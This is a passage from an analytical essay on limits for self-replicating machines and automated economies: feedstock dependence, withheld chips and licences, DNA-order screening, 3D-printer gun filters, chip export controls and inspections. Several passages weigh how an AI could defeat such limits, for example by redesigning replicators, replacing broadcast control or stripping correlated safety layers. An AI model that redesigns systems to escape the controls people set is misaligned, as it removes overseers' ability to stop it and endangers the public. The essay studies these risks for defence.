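A replicator could also be designed to depend on a material that doesn't exist in nature. Biologists have done something similar with bacteria designed to treat gut disease, by removing a gene for making thymidine, an ingredient of DNA. According to Freitas and Merkle, the bacteria can live in the gut, where thymidine is available, but die within 72 hours elsewhere. An entirely artificial feedstock would be a stricter limit, since the replicator could not find it anywhere in nature. To get around this limit, an AI would have to redesign the replicator to use natural materials or gain control of a factory that makes the feedstock.

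The most practical import to withhold from ordinary robot factories is a finished part, most obviously chips. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chipmaking machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it, so a factory could not easily start making its own. For a molecular arm that builds its own parts, the ratio is only about 50. A nanofactory might therefore have little trouble making a missing part, so its designers would have to deliberately exclude that ability.

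One molecular design combines several of these limits. It has two facing surfaces on which tiny robotic arms build more arms. Freitas and Merkle consider it very safe because the arms need ready-made parts, outside power and control signals from a computer. The number of arms can still grow exponentially, from one to two, four, eight and so on, until they cover both surfaces.

Controlling a part also lets a regulator cap the number of machines. Suppose the regulator releases a million processors a year, each robot needs one, and a fifth of the robots fail every year. The number of robots can't exceed 5 million, because at that point every new processor goes into a replacement. However, if the regulator stopped deliveries, half the robots would still be working three and a half years later. Controlling an import that expires quickly would allow a much faster stop. If each robot needed a new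 digital licence every 30 days, withholding licences would stop all of them within a month, unless someone had removed the check.

### What an AI could redesign

These limits all assume that changing the design is hard:

| Limit | What people supply | What a redesign would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast control | Instructions | Another source of instructions that the machines accept |
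| Artificial feedstock | A material or fuel | A process that uses natural materials, or a way to make the feedstock |
| Missing part | A component such as a processor | A way to make the part or do without it |

Broadcast control is probably the weakest of these limits against a capable AI, because AI systems are best at changing software. A new feedstock would require experiments, which take time even in a well-equipped laboratory. Replacing leading-edge chips would probably be hardest, since it would require either a large industry or a new way to make processors.

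Jacobstein recommends using several layers of control, which should work very well against accidents. If three independent limits each had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, all three would fail in the same year about once in a million years. If an AI was trying to remove the limits, their failures would not be independent, because an AI able to redesign one part of the system could probably redesign the others too.

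Freitas and Merkle thought that putting an AI inside a replicator would increase the danger to the public and that most replicators would not need one. They estimated that even a sophisticated medical nanorobot would need at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power of a human-level intelligence. Writing in 2004, they also expected simple replicators to arrive long before such an intelligence, but AI has since advanced much faster than molecular machinery. If that continues, AI systems will probably help design the first replicators, and keeping AI out of the replicators themselves would then do little to prevent a redesign.

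### Screening DNA orders

Another approach is to restrict what a machine can make for its users. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes a "limited assembler" that would make only approved products and could not copy itself. Today's rules for DNA and 3D printers instead try to block a short list of dangerous products and allow everything else. This burdens users less but offers no protection against dangers that aren't on the list.

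| Measure | Duty | Who bears it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework (2024) | Buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines only from suppliers that follow the screening rules | Researchers, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Life sciences research with federal funding |
| EU Biotech Act (proposed in December 2025) | Screen orders and customers | Suppliers of DNA and of machines that make it | The EU market |
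| UK guidance (October 2024) | Screen orders and customers, without legal force | Suppliers and buyers | The United Kingdom |
| US state printer bills (2026, as introduced) | Make printers refuse gun parts | Printer makers and sellers | Printers sold in the state |

Screening a DNA order means comparing its sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness agency (ASPR), screening is needed because DNA sequences are openly available and the technology for making DNA keeps improving, so someone with bad intentions could buy or make dangerous genetic material.

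The United States began with voluntary screening guidance in 2010. The White House science office (OSTP) made screening a condition of federal research money in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), following an executive order on AI. The framework also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says manufacturers should build screening into these machines so that they check each sequence before making it. A synthesizer with built-in screening is probably the closest existing equivalent to a limited assembler.

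In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework for screening nucleic acid synthesis. In early September 2026, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still carried a notice that the new version was not available. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), a review of the rules, concluded that the way forward was uncertain.

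The clearest gap is that the screening requirements don't cover research without federal money. In *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to extend the requirements to such research and to give regulators clear authority over benchtop machines. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that in June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

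If suppliers with 80% of the market screened their orders, they would check most accidental or careless orders, but a determined buyer would need only one supplier that didn't screen. The EU proposal would partly address this by requiring suppliers to screen regardless of who pays for the research. It needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states to become law, and it would apply only to the EU market.

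Screening against lists of known dangers also has limits. Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software missed many versions of dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening can therefore improve, but developers have to keep updating it as design tools get better.

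The biological route to independence from human industry starts with custom-made DNA and proteins. Screening orders would make it harder for an AI to obtain a known pathogen, but could miss a new kind of replicator unless it included parts of a known danger. Checking customers would still help, because a supplier can ask what an unusual order is for even if the sequence matches no known danger.

### 3D printers that refuse gun parts

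In early 2026 politicians in several American states proposed requiring 3D printers to detect and block attempts to make gun parts. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York included the idea in her budget proposals, which defined printers broadly enough to include some machines that cut material away, such as computer-controlled mills. Washington's House Bill 2321, as introduced, would require blocking software on printers sold from July 2027. California's Assembly Bill 2047, as introduced, would eventually limit sales to models on a state-approved list.

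These bills come closer than DNA screening to the general problem of controlling what an automated factory makes, but they also show how hard that problem is. A supplier can infer a good deal about what a molecule does from its DNA sequence, but a part's shape reveals much less about its use, because a tube, spring or bracket could belong to a gun or to something harmless. A filter strict enough to catch the dangerous parts would also block many harmless ones.

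Suppose 100 of every million print jobs are for gun parts, and a filter catches 99% of these but also blocks one in a thousand harmless jobs. It would stop 99 jobs for gun parts and about 1,000 harmless jobs, so more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. Owners would have a strong reason to want the filter removed. A filter that only annoys people at home could be very expensive in a factory that makes thousands of different parts.

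Rules on new sales also don't cover printers that people already own or build themselves, such as the RepRap. Because a RepRap can help its owner make more machines, it is much harder for a state to regulate than a shop.

### Binder's case that restraint would fail

Limits on single products are modest compared with a decision to forgo a fully automated economy. Binder doubts that such a decision could last, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another. If the United States gave up the robots and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology, and Binder concludes that someone would accept it.

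The arithmetic supports his concern. If a country with 1% of the world's industry doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew at 3% a year, it would overtake everyone else combined in about seven years. If its output doubled every two years, it would take between 14 and 15 years. The transition to fast growth would add a few years at the start, but other governments would still have to respond fairly quickly.

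Industrial output also matters for military power. Binder points out that an automated economy would need no workers in its arms factories and fewer soldiers, so a small population would no longer be much of a handicap. A government that trusted its neighbours to hold back would therefore risk its security as well as lost income.

Restraint would also have to last indefinitely. If there were a 5% chance each year that some capable country broke an agreement, it would have about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and an 8% chance of lasting 50. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that an agreement is more likely to delay what it prohibits than to prevent it permanently.

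### Chips as a point of control

Binder's phrase "almost anywhere" is more accurate for steel mills and robot factories than for chips. The few companies that make leading-edge processors and the equipment for them are mostly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. If those governments worked together, they could withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from a country that refused to limit what its automated machines make, much like withholding a part that a replicator can't make for itself.

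The control would be weak at first and stronger later. At 16 workers per AI chip, the very uncertain estimate given earlier, 10 million robots need about 600,000 chips, which a country might already own or be able to buy through intermediaries. After the number of robots doubled seven times, the country would need about 80 million chips, far too many to obtain in secret. Growth would slow unless the country could make its own chips, perhaps with older equipment.

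Existing export controls have delayed China's advanced chipmaking without stopping it. China has not been able to buy ASML's EUV machines, but Chinese companies have made fairly advanced chips with older lithography equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. Governments can also control software quickly. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. But a copied model is much easier to move across a border than a lithography machine.

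Chip controls aren't a complete answer to Binder's argument, because the countries that control chips could also build automated economies most easily, so they would have to restrain themselves as well as everyone else. They might find it easier to agree on a weaker limit, under which each country could automate its factories but had to get essential chips from suppliers that the others could inspect. Each would keep most of the economic benefit. However, the countries with the strongest chip industries would have the least reason to accept inspection, and any country could later build its own supply.

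### Inspections and earlier controls

Ordinary factories would be fairly easy for other countries to monitor. An economy that doubled every year would have to build as much industry each year as it already had, and satellites could detect the construction and new power stations. Inspectors could also count chips and robots. They would find it harder to tell a permitted automated factory from a forbidden one, since both might use the same machines. The two might differ in where their output went, so inspectors would need access to delivery records and probably to the factory's control software.

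Limits would be much harder to enforce on a nanofactory, because it might fit on a desk and run on simple chemicals. According to Jacobstein, countries can control the scarce materials needed for nuclear weapons, but mature nanotechnology could use carbon. He thinks advanced sensors might eventually make inspections more effective, especially if the inspectors had better technology than the countries they inspected.

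The record of arms control fits this contrast. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. Biological weapons need no comparably scarce material, and the 1972 treaty that bans them has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. Chemical weapons are an intermediate case. International inspectors visit civilian chemical plants, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention.

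Restraint would be harder to sustain than the nuclear comparison suggests, because countries gave up weapons in these cases, while an automated economy would also produce houses, medicines and most other things people want. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that mandatory screening would help responsible American companies, because suppliers that refused to screen would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. A group of rich countries could similarly reduce the pressure to abandon shared limits by refusing to buy goods from factories that ignored them. This would work best against a country that depended on exports, and less well against one whose automated industry had become nearly self-sufficient.
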